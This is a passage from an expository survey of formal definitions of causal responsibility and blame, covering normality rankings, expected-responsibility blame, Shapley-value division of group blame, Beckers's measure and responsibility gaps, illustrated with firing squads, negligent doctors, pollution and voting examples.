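A list of allowable settings is a crude way to exclude far-fetched contingencies. Halpern and Hitchcock instead ranked *worlds* by how normal they are, where a world gives a value to every variable. Normality can depend on what usually happens, on moral rules or on conventions, and some pairs of worlds cannot be compared. A contingency counts only if the world in which the action changes and the outcome does not occur is at least as normal as the actual world. Then k is the smallest number of changes among the remaining contingencies.

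For example, suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, so he stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have treated him. If the model has a variable for each doctor, every doctor's omission is pivotal and has degree 1. But doctors don't normally treat patients assigned to someone else, so a world in which one of the 99 steps in is less normal than the actual one, and the degree of their omissions drops to 0. The assigned doctor's omission keeps its degree of 1, because a world in which that doctor remembers is more normal than the actual one.

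The ranking also changes the result for the bodyguard who put an antidote in coffee that nobody had poisoned. Halpern treats the world with poison and no antidote as not comparable with the actual one, so this contingency doesn't count and the bodyguard's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0.

Normality works less well for Suzy and Billy under the modified definition. Suppose we rank the world in which Billy throws and misses as less normal than what happened. The original definition can still use the contingency in which Billy doesn't throw, but the modified one can't, because he did throw. Suzy's throw is then no longer a cause by itself. Instead, the two throws together are a cause, and each has degree 1/2, so Billy has the same degree as in the model that left out whose stone hit.

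| Variables, definition and restriction | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Throws only, original definition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Throws and hits, original definition | 1 | 0 |
| Throws and hits, original definition, Billy can't miss | 1/2 | 0 |
| Throws and hits, modified definition | 1/2 | 0 |
| Throws and hits, modified definition, Billy can't miss | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Rosenberg and Glymour make this a central complaint in *Joseph Y. Halpern's Actual Causality* (2018), their review of Halpern's 2016 book. Halpern acknowledges that naming both throws as the joint cause "seems inappropriate", but replies that a world in which Billy misses may not be so abnormal. The reviewers object that Billy's accuracy is the whole point of the example, and compare the reply to arguing "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". Halpern also offers several other ways to use normality. In their view, all of them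 fail on the two stones, which the modified definition gets right without appealing to normality.

### Does the number measure the event or the description?

A critic can say that a number that depends on this many modelling choices measures the modeller's description and not anyone's responsibility. Halpern, in *Actual Causality*, aims for a definition that matches ordinary language and would help a jury, but two lawyers could each present a model that suits their client. Halpern recognizes this danger and points out that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world above every world the test would need.

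He replies that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, and that it is better to make them explicit. He adds that the modeller isn't free to invent a ranking of what is normal, because psychologists have studied what people treat as normal and the law has its own standards. For example, if a seat belt that met the legal standard breaks in an extreme crash, we blame the crash, but if the belt fell short of the standard, we can blame the belt.

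This reply works well against another of Rosenberg and Glymour's examples. A gang leader orders an obedient henchman to join him in a murder. Both shoot, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. Under the modified definition, only the leader's action is a cause, and the henchman's shot isn't even part of one. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable". They accept the same answer for a machine in which one faulty part makes another malfunction, because replacing the first part fixes the machine.

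But their model uses one variable for two things the leader did, giving the order and firing a gun. If we give each its own variable, the order is not a cause by itself, because without it the leader's own shot would still have killed the victim. But the victim would have lived if the leader had neither given the order nor fired, or if neither man had fired. Each of those pairs of actions is a cause, so the order and the two shots all have degree 1/2. The henchman now shares the responsibility, which is much more sensible, and the model describes the story more accurately. The "hits" variables also make the description more accurate, because a witness could report whose stone hit first.

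The reply is weaker when the two sides agree on all the facts. Someone who gives Suzy 1 and someone who gives her 1/2 can agree about who threw, whose stone hit and how good Billy's aim was. They differ only on whether to consider the possibility that he misses. No witness can settle that, and more data may not either. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when chance plays a part, several causal models can fit the same decision process exactly and still imply different outcomes had someone acted differently.

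A degree of responsibility is therefore incomplete without its model, including the values its variables can take and the contingencies that count. Stating the model is easy for a simple vote with a published rule, since almost everyone would write down the same equations. But for two stones and a bottle, a researcher who chose the model after seeing people's ratings could match a rating of either 1 or 1/2 for Suzy.

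## A firing squad with one live round: blame as expected responsibility

A degree of responsibility depends on all the facts of a case, including facts that nobody involved could have known. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets, the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. The prisoner would have lived if the marksman with the live bullets had not fired, so that marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0. But all ten did the same thing with the same information, so it seems wrong to blame only one of them.

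The *degree of blame* is the same for every marksman, because it averages a person's responsibility over everything that person considered possible. Each marksman considers ten cases equally likely. In one he has the live bullets and his degree of responsibility is 1, and in the other nine it is 0. Each marksman's degree of blame is therefore 1/10, including the one who killed the prisoner.

### The definition

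Someone about to act can be unsure about the facts, as when a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has high blood pressure. One can also be unsure how the world works, as when the doctor doesn't know what a drug does to people with high blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern allow for both kinds of doubt by defining a *situation* as a pair (M, u), made up of a model and a context. An *epistemic state* is a pair (K, Pr), where K is the set of situations that the agent considers possible before acting and Pr gives each of them a probability. The degree of blame of setting X to x for an outcome φ is then

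db(K, Pr, X ← x, φ) = Σ dr((M_{X←x}, u), X = x, φ) · Pr((M, u)),

where the sum runs over all the situations (M, u) in K. In words, we take each situation in turn, work out how responsible the action would be for the outcome there, multiply by the situation's probability and add up the results.

M_{X←x} is the model M with the action imposed on it. The definition needs this because K describes the world before the agent has acted. A forest fire that Halpern uses as a warm-up shows the difference. Someone considers three situations equally likely:

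- Lightning strikes, nobody drops a match, and either would be enough to start a fire.
- Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either would be enough.
- Both happen, and the wood is so wet that a fire needs both.

The match has degree of responsibility 0, 1/2 and 1 in these three situations, so its expected responsibility is 1/2. That is the right answer for an investigator who doesn't know whether the arsonist dropped a match. For an arsonist deciding whether to drop it, we have to assume the match is dropped in all three situations. The first situation then has both lightning and a match, so the match's degree there rises from 0 to 1/2, and the average rises to 2/3.

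Chockler and Halpern use beliefs from before the act because people shouldn't be to blame for an outcome they had no reason to expect. As a result, the actual situation doesn't affect the degree of blame. Suppose two drivers glance at their phones on the same stretch of road, with the same beliefs about the risk, and only one of them hits a pedestrian. Their degrees of blame for hitting a pedestrian are equal. This fits the view that luck should not affect blame, but experiments suggest that most people don't judge that way.

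A person's degrees of responsibility and blame can therefore be at opposite extremes. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds blanks has degree of responsibility 1 and degree of blame 0. The same is true of the child who pokes at a gun's trigger and kills his father, if it never occurred to him that the gun might fire. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets has degree of responsibility 0 and degree of blame 1. A marksman's degree of blame is the probability he gives to having the live bullets. We can also use his probabilities to work out the blame of the other nine, so a degree of blame is always relative to somebody's beliefs.

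Computing it takes a polynomial-time calculation that may ask a whole batch of hard questions at once, from the class Σ₂ᴾ in general models and from NP in two-valued ones, and Chockler and Halpern proved that the problem is complete for the corresponding classes. (Under the 2005 definition of cause, as Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved, two-valued models are no easier than general ones here either.)

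### Suzy's blame before she throws

The firing squad is a simple case because every degree of responsibility in it is 0 or 1. Chockler and Halpern also work through a version of the two stone throwers in which some degrees are fractions. Billy can hold back, throw normally, or throw extra hard. If he throws extra hard, his stone and Suzy's hit the bottle at the same moment. Suzy considers four situations equally likely. Her degree of responsibility in one of them depends on whether we may suppose that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses.

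| Situation | Suzy's responsibility if Billy may miss | If he may not |
|---|---|---|
| Billy has already thrown and the bottle has shattered | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard and both stones hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Billy throws normally and Suzy's stone hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame (average of the four) | 5/8 | 1/2 |

In the first situation, her throw can't be a cause because the bottle broke before she acted. The dispute over whether Billy can miss affects only the third situation. The choice of model changes her responsibility there by 1/2 but her blame by only 1/8, because she gives that situation a probability of 1/4. Averaging therefore makes the choice of model matter less in this example.

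If Suzy watches what happens after she throws, she learns which situation she was in. Relative to her new beliefs, her degree of blame equals her degree of responsibility in that situation. Halpern suggests using her earlier beliefs if she is deciding whether to throw, and her later ones if she is looking back.

### What a doctor knew, and what the doctor should have known

The choice of beliefs matters more when ignorance is itself a fault. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure gives it to a patient with that condition, and the patient dies from it. The treatment was the only cause of death, so its degree of responsibility is 1.

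The degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor actually believed beforehand. The drug kills in none of the situations the doctor considered possible, so every term in the sum is zero.

A lawyer for the family could argue that these are the wrong beliefs to use, because the medical literature documents the side effect well and the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had, the degree of blame is high. It is high only if the doctor should have done both. If three patients in ten have high blood pressure, a doctor who had read the literature but measured nothing would have given the patient's death a probability of 0.3, and the degree of blame would be 0.3. With the measurement as well, the degree of blame would be close to 1.

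The patient's death makes it more likely that the drug was dangerous, although something else might have killed the patient. The degree of blame will therefore probably be higher relative to the doctor's beliefs after the death than relative to the doctor's original beliefs.

Halpern calls the definition "agnostic" about which of these epistemic states to use. He suggests that the doctor's actual beliefs matter for intent, and that the beliefs the doctor should have had may be more appropriate for liability. According to the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, different legal theories have treated each of the three states as relevant to responsibility. Courts also have to find out what people believed, and Halpern mentions companies and defendants who delete e-mails to hide what they knew and when.

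A definition can reasonably leave this choice open, but a single number can then hide an important difference. Suppose another doctor, unlike the careless one, measured the patient's blood pressure, knew that the drug would kill, and gave it anyway. Relative to what each should have known, both doctors have a degree of blame close to 1. To distinguish carelessness from murder, we also have to calculate blame relative to what each actually believed, which gives 0 for the careless doctor and about 1 for the other.

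### A hundred dollars for a cold

Beliefs held after the act can also help set damages. In an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer, spraying insecticide raises nearby people's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300 in pain and lost work. Joe sprays his cornfield and a neighbour catches a cold. How much should Joe pay?

Chockler and Halpern's model divides people exposed to a cold into three groups. About 20% fall ill whether or not anyone sprays, 10% only if someone sprays nearby, and 70% stay well either way. Nobody knows which group the neighbour belongs to.

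Before anyone is ill, the spraying raises the neighbour's expected loss by $30, from $60 to $90. Under the definition, Joe's degree of blame at this stage is 1/10, because spraying makes a difference only to the vulnerable 10%, and a tenth of $300 is also $30.

Once the neighbour has a cold, we can rule out the group that stays well. The other two groups were 20% and 10% of people, so the neighbour would have fallen ill anyway with probability 2/3 and was vulnerable to the spray with probability 1/3. Joe's spraying is a cause of the cold only if the neighbour was vulnerable, and it then has degree of responsibility 1. His degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. (Chockler and Halpern's text swaps the two groups at one point, so that spraying is a cause for the people who would have caught a cold anyway. That would make the blame 2/3, so it must be a slip.)

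The two amounts are consistent. If Joe has 100 neighbours, his spraying costs them $30 each on average, or $3,000 in all. If he pays $100 to each of the 30 expected to catch a cold, he also pays $3,000. But $2,000 of that goes to the 20 who would have been ill anyway, while the 10 Joe harmed get back only a third of their loss.

Courts have often used an all-or-nothing rule in such cases. Under the "doubling of risk" test, a claimant must show that the exposure more than doubled the risk, which makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused the illness. Joe's spraying multiplies the risk by only 1.5, so his neighbour would get nothing. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a British case, *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), in which exposure to asbestos at work had multiplied a claimant's risk of mesothelioma,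 a cancer, by about 1.18. The UK Supreme Court still held the workplace exposure fully responsible, because it had "materially increased the risk".

Luo and colleagues propose a statistical method for dividing responsibility in cases like these. For a single risk factor, they subtract the risk without the factor from the risk with it, then divide by the risk with it. Joe's numbers give (30 − 20)/30 = 1/3, the same as his degree of blame. A risk ratio of 1.18 would give about 15%.

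Their main interest is in two factors at once. In one set of data, lung cancer occurred in 0.12% of people with no exposure, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% of those with both exposures. A patient who had both and got cancer belongs to one of five groups, depending on what would have happened without one or both of them. The method assigns shares within each group and then averages over the groups, just as the degree of blame averages over situations. The shares differ from Chockler and Halpern's degrees in one row:

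| The patient gets cancer | Luo and colleagues' shares (smoking, asbestos) | Chockler and Halpern's degrees (smoking, asbestos) |
|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 50%, 50% | 1, 1 |
| With either exposure | 50%, 50% | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only with smoking | 100%, 0% | 1, 0 |
| Only with asbestos | 0%, 100% | 0, 1 |
| With or without exposure | 0%, 0% | 0, 0 |

On these data, smoking gets (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12)/(2 × 4.51), or 51.77%, of the responsibility. Asbestos gets 45.57%, and background causes get the remaining 2.66%. The calculation assumes that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that people in the four exposure categories don't differ in other ways that affect their risk.

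If we average Chockler and Halpern's degrees over the same groups, smoking gets between 85% and 91% and asbestos between 79% and 85%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because degrees of responsibility are not shares. They are ranges because we can't work out the exact size of each group from the four cancer rates. If the "either exposure" group is larger by some number of patients, the "both exposures" group must be larger by the same number, and the two single-cause groups must each be smaller by it. These changes cancel out when we average Luo and colleagues' shares, which gives a single figure for each exposure, but not when we average Chockler and Halpern's degrees.

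The 50–50 split is one possible rule, and Luo and colleagues also try others. A rule that gives workplace exposure more weight, on the ground that an employer's negligence is worse than smoking, assigns asbestos a share of 56% to 57%. Their method is suited to dividing a bill.

### Experiments on what the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern count an agent's knowledge only in blame, not in responsibility. People don't seem to separate the two so neatly. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), in *Causation by Ignorance*, ran three experiments with stories much like the one about the doctor. Some participants read about a Dr Jones who gives a patient a new blood-thinning drug that causes leg cramps in people with a certain blood type, while others read about a gardener or a baker at work. Everyone read two versions of the same story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the agent had caused the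 harm. In the second and third experiments, participants also rated how blameworthy the agent was for not knowing about the danger.

| Versions compared | Participants | Mean causal rating | Mean blame for not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew of the danger / did not know | 121 | 6.22 / 3.96 | not asked |
| Agent ignored an e-mail with the warning / a spam filter deleted it | 150 | 5.73 / 3.52 | 6.09 / 2.75 |
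| Agent ignored an e-mail that lacked the warning / read it | 133 | 3.96 / 3.07 | 3.47 / 2.43 |

Giving the drug was pivotal in every version, so its degree of responsibility is always 1, but the causal ratings range from about 3 to above 6. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, had already found that people see an agent as less of a cause when the agent could not have foreseen the outcome. Researchers who compare people's causal ratings with the degree of responsibility should therefore keep the agents' knowledge constant, or it will affect the results.

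The degree of blame fits the pattern better, but only if we change the epistemic state from one experiment to the next. In the first experiment, the agent's actual beliefs are enough, since they give high blame for the agent who knew and none for the one who didn't. In the second, the agent is ignorant in both versions, so actual beliefs give 0 both times, and we have to use what the agent should have known, which includes the contents of an unread e-mail but not of a deleted one. Even this fails in the third experiment, where reading the e-mail would have taught the agent nothing, yet participants still gave higher causal ratings to the agent who hadn't read it.

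Kirfel and Lagnado suggest that people imagine an e-mail that did contain the warning, which only the agent who reads e-mails would have seen. That would be a contingency in Chockler and Halpern's sense, applied to what the agent knew. Participants' answers in the first experiment give this some support. When they had to say what could have gone differently, they mostly changed what the knowing agent did but were far more likely to change what the ignorant agent knew. They may also have been judging what sort of person leaves work e-mails unread. Kirfel and Lagnado acknowledge that participants may have decided how much to blame the agent first and adjusted their causal ratings to match. Showing everyone both versions probably also made the differences larger by drawing attention to the one detail that had changed.

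How easily the agent could have found out also matters. In the four studies of *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, people held ignorant agents responsible for a bad outcome if the information was easy to get and the agents hadn't cared to get it. They were less likely to do so if the information was hard to get. The formula has no term for how hard it is to find out, so whoever applies it has to consider this when deciding what the agent should have known.

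Knowledge may explain part of the effect of normality. *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* argues that people give an unusual action a higher causal rating because its unusualness changes what the agents in the story know. If so, some of what Halpern and Hitchcock build into their ranking of worlds belongs in the epistemic state instead.

Studies of negligence give mixed results. Nobes et al. (2023) asked 300 people about someone who accidentally kills a suspected intruder, with either a bat or a gun, who turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Ratings of blame, punishment and wrongness depended substantially on how negligent participants thought the killer had been, and little on the weapon or the victim's identity. This is roughly what a measure based on expected harm would predict. But in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010), only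 ratings of causal impact, not foreseeability, predicted blame.

The clearest conflict with the formula comes from Cushman (2008), who compared how beliefs, desires, causation and consequences affect several kinds of moral judgment. Whether people called an act wrong depended mainly on the agent's state of mind, while how much they blamed or punished the agent also depended on whether the agent had caused harm. The formula's degree of blame ignores whether any harm occurred, so in this respect it is closer to people's judgments of wrongness than to their judgments of blame. Cushman also found that people are more lenient towards someone who tries to cause harm and fails if the same harm then happens in some other way than if it doesn't happen at all. The agent's beliefs before the act are the same in both cases, so the formula can't reproduce this difference.

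None of these experiments tests the expected-value formula. They compare agents who knew with agents who didn't, or have participants judge how foreseeable or negligent something was, but they don't give the agent a set of situations with probabilities and compare the ratings with the weighted average. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues cite experiments in support of the degree of responsibility but none for the degree of blame. A direct test would be easy to design. Participants could read about squads of two, five or ten marksmen with one loaded rifle in each, for which the formula predicts blame of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10. They would also need to read about situations like Suzy's, in which two people share an outcome that either could have caused alone. The degree of blame in the squads is just the probability of having fired the fatal shot, so the squads can't show whether people average degrees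 of responsibility.

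## Ten live rounds and an overloaded porch: measures that weigh or divide responsibility

Suppose now that all ten rifles hold live rounds and the ten bullets hit the prisoner at the same moment, each enough to kill him. One man's shot would have been pivotal only if the other nine had held their fire, so k = 9 and each man's degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1/10. The marksmen were certain of all these facts, so each man's degree of blame is also 1/10.

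The squad with one live round got the same figure, although the two cases don't seem alike. With one live round, each man takes a one-in-ten chance of killing the prisoner. With ten, each man knows that his bullet will be fatal, but also that the prisoner will die whatever he does. Later measures differ in how much weight they give each of these facts.

### What one marksman could have changed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), compare what someone did with the other actions available. Let a be the action taken, a′ an alternative and φ the bad outcome. The probabilities are the agent's own from before the act, or the ones the agent should have had. The first step is to find how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the outcome:

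δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

The second step is a discount for cost, where c(a) is the expected cost of an action to the agent:

degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ(a, a′) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)]/N

The overall degree is the highest value across the alternatives. In one of their examples, six people die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth dies only with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no drawback, 0.8 for the sixth.

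The discount reduces the blame on people like Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Without it, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's death would be 1. The number N determines how much costs matter. It must be larger than the cost of any available action, but how much larger is a judgment about the situation. Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0 if N is just above the cost of dying, and approaches 1 as N grows.

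A marksman who is sure that the other nine will fire is not blameworthy at all, whatever the costs, because the prisoner dies with probability 1 whether or not he fires, so δ = 0. All ten can be equally sure of the others, and then nobody is blameworthy for a death that all ten brought about. A little doubt raises a marksman's blameworthiness only slightly. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that all the others will refuse, δ is 0.05. If refusing would cost him 40 more than firing, in punishment say, and N is 100, his blameworthiness is 0.05 × 60/100 = 0.03.

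If only one rifle had held a live round and the same man hadn't known whose it was, he could have lowered the prisoner's chance of dying from 1 to 9/10 by holding his fire. Ignoring costs, his blameworthiness would have been 1/10. Loading the other nine rifles therefore reduces his blameworthiness from 1/10 to 0, which is hard to accept.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the problem in a case where fishermen all overfish until the stocks collapse, each expecting the others to overfish. They found it "disconcerting" that each might deserve much less than an equal share of the blame. Judging the fishermen by the beliefs they should have had, as with the careless doctor, doesn't solve this, because their actual beliefs were reasonable and correct.

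### Blaming the squad and dividing the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, fix the measure by first assigning blame to the group. They ask how much the members could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, whether or not they wanted to, and reduce the blame according to how difficult or expensive coordinating would have been. In their version of the example, there are 100 fishermen, and the fish die out if at least 10 overfish. If the fishermen could have set up fines or sensors cheaply, the group is very blameworthy. If no two of them speak the same language, it is hardly blameworthy.

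A full model of how a group might coordinate would be too complicated, so the definition skips the details and assigns a cost directly to each probability distribution the group could have brought about. It gives every smaller group a degree of blameworthiness in the same way. A larger group's degree can't be lower than that of any group inside it, because the larger group could always leave the work to those members.

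To divide the blame of the whole group, they use the Shapley value. Imagine the members joining one by one, in random order, an effort to prevent the outcome. Each newcomer raises the group's blameworthiness by some amount, possibly zero, and a member's share is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With n members, and gb(G) for the blameworthiness of a group G, the share of member j is

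Σ [(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)!/n!] × [gb(G) − gb(G without j)],

where the sum runs over every group G that contains j, and |G| is the number of people in it.

Suppose the marksmen can agree to hold fire at no cost, and nobody can influence a man who hasn't joined the agreement. If only nine agree, the tenth still shoots, so the group's blameworthiness stays at 0 until the last man joins, when it rises to 1. Each man is last in a tenth of the possible joining orders, so each gets 1/10. If refusing together would cost 40 when N is 100, the squad's blameworthiness is 0.6 and each man's share is 0.06. If they had no way to coordinate, each share would be 0. The 100 fishermen would get 1/100 each if coordination had no cost, compared with a degree of responsibility of 1/91.

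The Shapley value is not an arbitrary choice here. Friedenberg and Halpern lay down three conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the individual shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the members doesn't change anyone's share.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if a member adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another, that member's share is at least as large there.

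The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three.

The main example is a committee of seven in which a bill needs four yes votes. Five members vote no and the bill fails. Member 1, who voted no, had thought each of the others 60% likely to vote yes. She also believed that any n members could put pressure on the committee, at a cost of 100 each, and so raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Switching her own vote would have cost her 2,000. Each of the others differs from her in one respect.

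| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Switching her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 each | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Others start at 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the first row, member 1 votes no, and without pressure the bill passes with probability 0.544. If all seven apply pressure, each of the other members has a 95% chance of voting yes, and the bill passes with probability 0.998, a gain of 0.453. The pressure costs 700, and the published figure of 0.390 fits N = 5,000, since 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390.

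In member 3's row, weaker pressure lowers the group's blame but raises hers, because her own vote matters more when pressure works badly. Member 6 voted for the bill and still gets a small share of the blame for its failure, because she could have pressured her colleagues. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, she would get 0 and each no voter would get 1/2. The shares in the last column aren't parts of a single total, because each row uses a different member's beliefs and costs.

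The efficiency condition is the easiest of the three to doubt. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can't always be divided, just as one can't say how much each ingredient contributes to a good stew's flavour. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would probably reject the condition. Their measure also depends on whether people blame a group less when coordination looks difficult, which they planned to test in experiments.

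### Choosing to be a cause

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Sander Beckers thinks the individual marksman is responsible even if the squad could not have coordinated. He calls it "an unacceptable result" that ten marksmen, each sure the others will shoot, would all escape responsibility. A marksman who knows the prisoner will die anyway can still choose not to be one of the killers.

One way to capture this is to ask whether the agent could have lowered the probability of *causing* the outcome, as the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed in 2012. For the marksman who is sure of the others, that probability is 1 if he fires and 0 if he doesn't. But Beckers has a counterexample. Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb with three detonators:

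- Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on.
- Detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on.
- Detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on.

The second assassin thinks it 60% likely that the first will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain. In fact the first assassin does nothing, and the bomb explodes through detonator 2. The second assassin is plainly responsible, yet he made it less likely that he would be a cause. Turning on switch 2 gave him a 40% chance of causing the explosion, because he would cause it only if switch 1 was off. Leaving switch 2 off would have given him a 60% chance, because he would have helped to set off detonator 1 if switch 1 was on.

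Beckers therefore ranks the probability of the outcome above the probability of causing it. Someone who caused an outcome is responsible for it if another action would have made the outcome less likely. If no action would have done that, they are still responsible when another action would have made them less likely to cause the outcome without making it more likely.

He also replaces the definition of cause. Suppose now that C shoots the prisoner *because* B doesn't fire the gun A loaded. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, since C would then have held his fire. Neither change alone would have saved him. Under Halpern's modified definition, A's loading and B's restraint are therefore jointly a cause, so A's loading is part of a cause of the death even though nobody fired that gun. Beckers's definition requires a cause to be a necessary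 member of a set of actual events that guarantees the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route. A's loading fails this test because it could contribute to the death only together with a shot from B.

For a degree of responsibility, one first finds the actions that make the outcome least likely and then, among those, the one least likely to cause it. The degree is

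d = (drop in the probability of the outcome) + α × (drop in the probability of causing it),

where a negative second term counts as zero and α says how much causing matters in itself. The assassin at switch 2 gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The marksman who is sure of the others gets 0 + α × 1 = α.

| Measure | One live round | Ten live rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | 1/10 each | 1/10 each |
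| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, no costs | 1/10 each | 0 each |
| Friedenberg and Halpern, free coordination | 1/10 each | 1/10 each |
| Beckers | (1 + α)/10 for the man with the live round, 0 for the rest | α each |

Beckers gives no value for α, so his formula doesn't yet determine how responsible a marksman is. But the number of marksmen makes no difference. Each member of a squad gets α, whether the squad has two members or a thousand, as long as they are all sure the others will do their part. This fits the view that killing someone is no better when others join in. But the formula also requires that the agent actually caused the outcome, which brings back the problem in the first column, where only one of ten men who did the same thing is responsible.

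A person's degree of responsibility also depends on what they expect others to do. Suppose two assassins both shoot, though one of them is known for rarely going through with a killing. The reliable assassin gives the hesitant one a 10% chance of shooting, and the hesitant one gives him a 90% chance. The reliable assassin's degree of responsibility is then 0.9 + α, and the hesitant one's is 0.1 + α. The reliable assassin is more responsible because he had reason to think that the victim's life depended on him.

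### When nobody qualifies

A *responsibility gap* is a bad outcome for which no individual is responsible. Here the agents are all competent and the gap comes from how they decide, though the term also covers harm done by agents that lack moral agency, such as animals or, on many views, AI systems. Work on such gaps usually interprets "could have done otherwise" strictly. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome only if, at some point, he had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. The ten marksmen had no such strategy, and neither did the six winners in a secret 6–5 ballot, although each of their votes was pivotal and has degree of responsibility 1.

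*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates this with the launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles. The President authorises a launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch alone. If the country is under attack and the President orders no retaliation, nobody is responsible for the missiles staying in their silos, because the President couldn't have guaranteed that both officers would turn their keys.

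They prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone can see the earlier moves has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however events unfold, they pass through a point at which one agent can force either result. For example, a dean may decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. The dean is responsible for every outcome, including the committee's, and no committee member ever is. A dictator closes the gap because he or she could have forced the opposite of whatever happened. More surprisingly, nothing else closes it. If agents can't see all the earlier moves, the result no longer holds exactly, and the class of procedures without gaps lies strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship.

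Other proposals leave the dictator out. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, consider factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 is enough to kill the fish in a river. If two factories act at once, every case in which the fish die falls in the gap. If factory B acts after A and knows what A did, B is responsible when it alone pollutes. If A has already polluted, neither is responsible, because B can no longer save the fish and A could not have guaranteed their survival, since B might have polluted anyway. But by not polluting, A could have guaranteed that somebody, namely B, would be responsible for any deaths. A is therefore "second-order" responsible, which means responsible for the gap.

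They prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, counting responsibility up to order n always leaves somebody responsible. If our ten marksmen fired one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones had done, only the first would be responsible, at the tenth order. This identifies an individual, but tenth-order responsibility is so far from "he could have saved the prisoner" that it is doubtful that anyone would recognise it as blame. It is also hard to check. Deciding whether orders up to d are enough to always leave somebody responsible is complete for the class Π_{2d+1}, so each extra order moves the problem two levels further up the hierarchy that begins with NP.

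A legislator can also close a responsibility gap with rules. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) looks for the smallest set of prohibitions that makes someone responsible for every bad outcome, either because they broke the law or because they could have prevented the outcome while others obeyed it. For our squad, forbidding nine of the men to fire would be enough. If the prisoner dies, either one of the nine broke the law or the tenth could have saved him. Forbidding only eight would leave two men free to shoot, and if both did, neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

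Whether there is a responsibility gap depends partly on how one describes the harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which three factories act at once, and none can guarantee that the fish survive in all three lakes. So if the harm is that fish die in at least one lake, no factory is responsible, whatever it does. But if the harm is that the fish in Lake B die, one factory is responsible because it could have dumped its waste in Lake A.

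The opposite mistake is to hold everyone responsible, which *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) calls a "glut". The paper measures how much agents moving through a shared space restrict one another's options. A group can do this even if no member does so alone, so the paper's algorithm looks for the smallest groups that have this effect. In the ten-rifle squad, the smallest group that could have saved the prisoner is the whole squad, so this approach needs a further rule, such as the Shapley value, to assign responsibility to individuals.

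### Dividing only what was avoidable

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to agents whose actions have uncertain results. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

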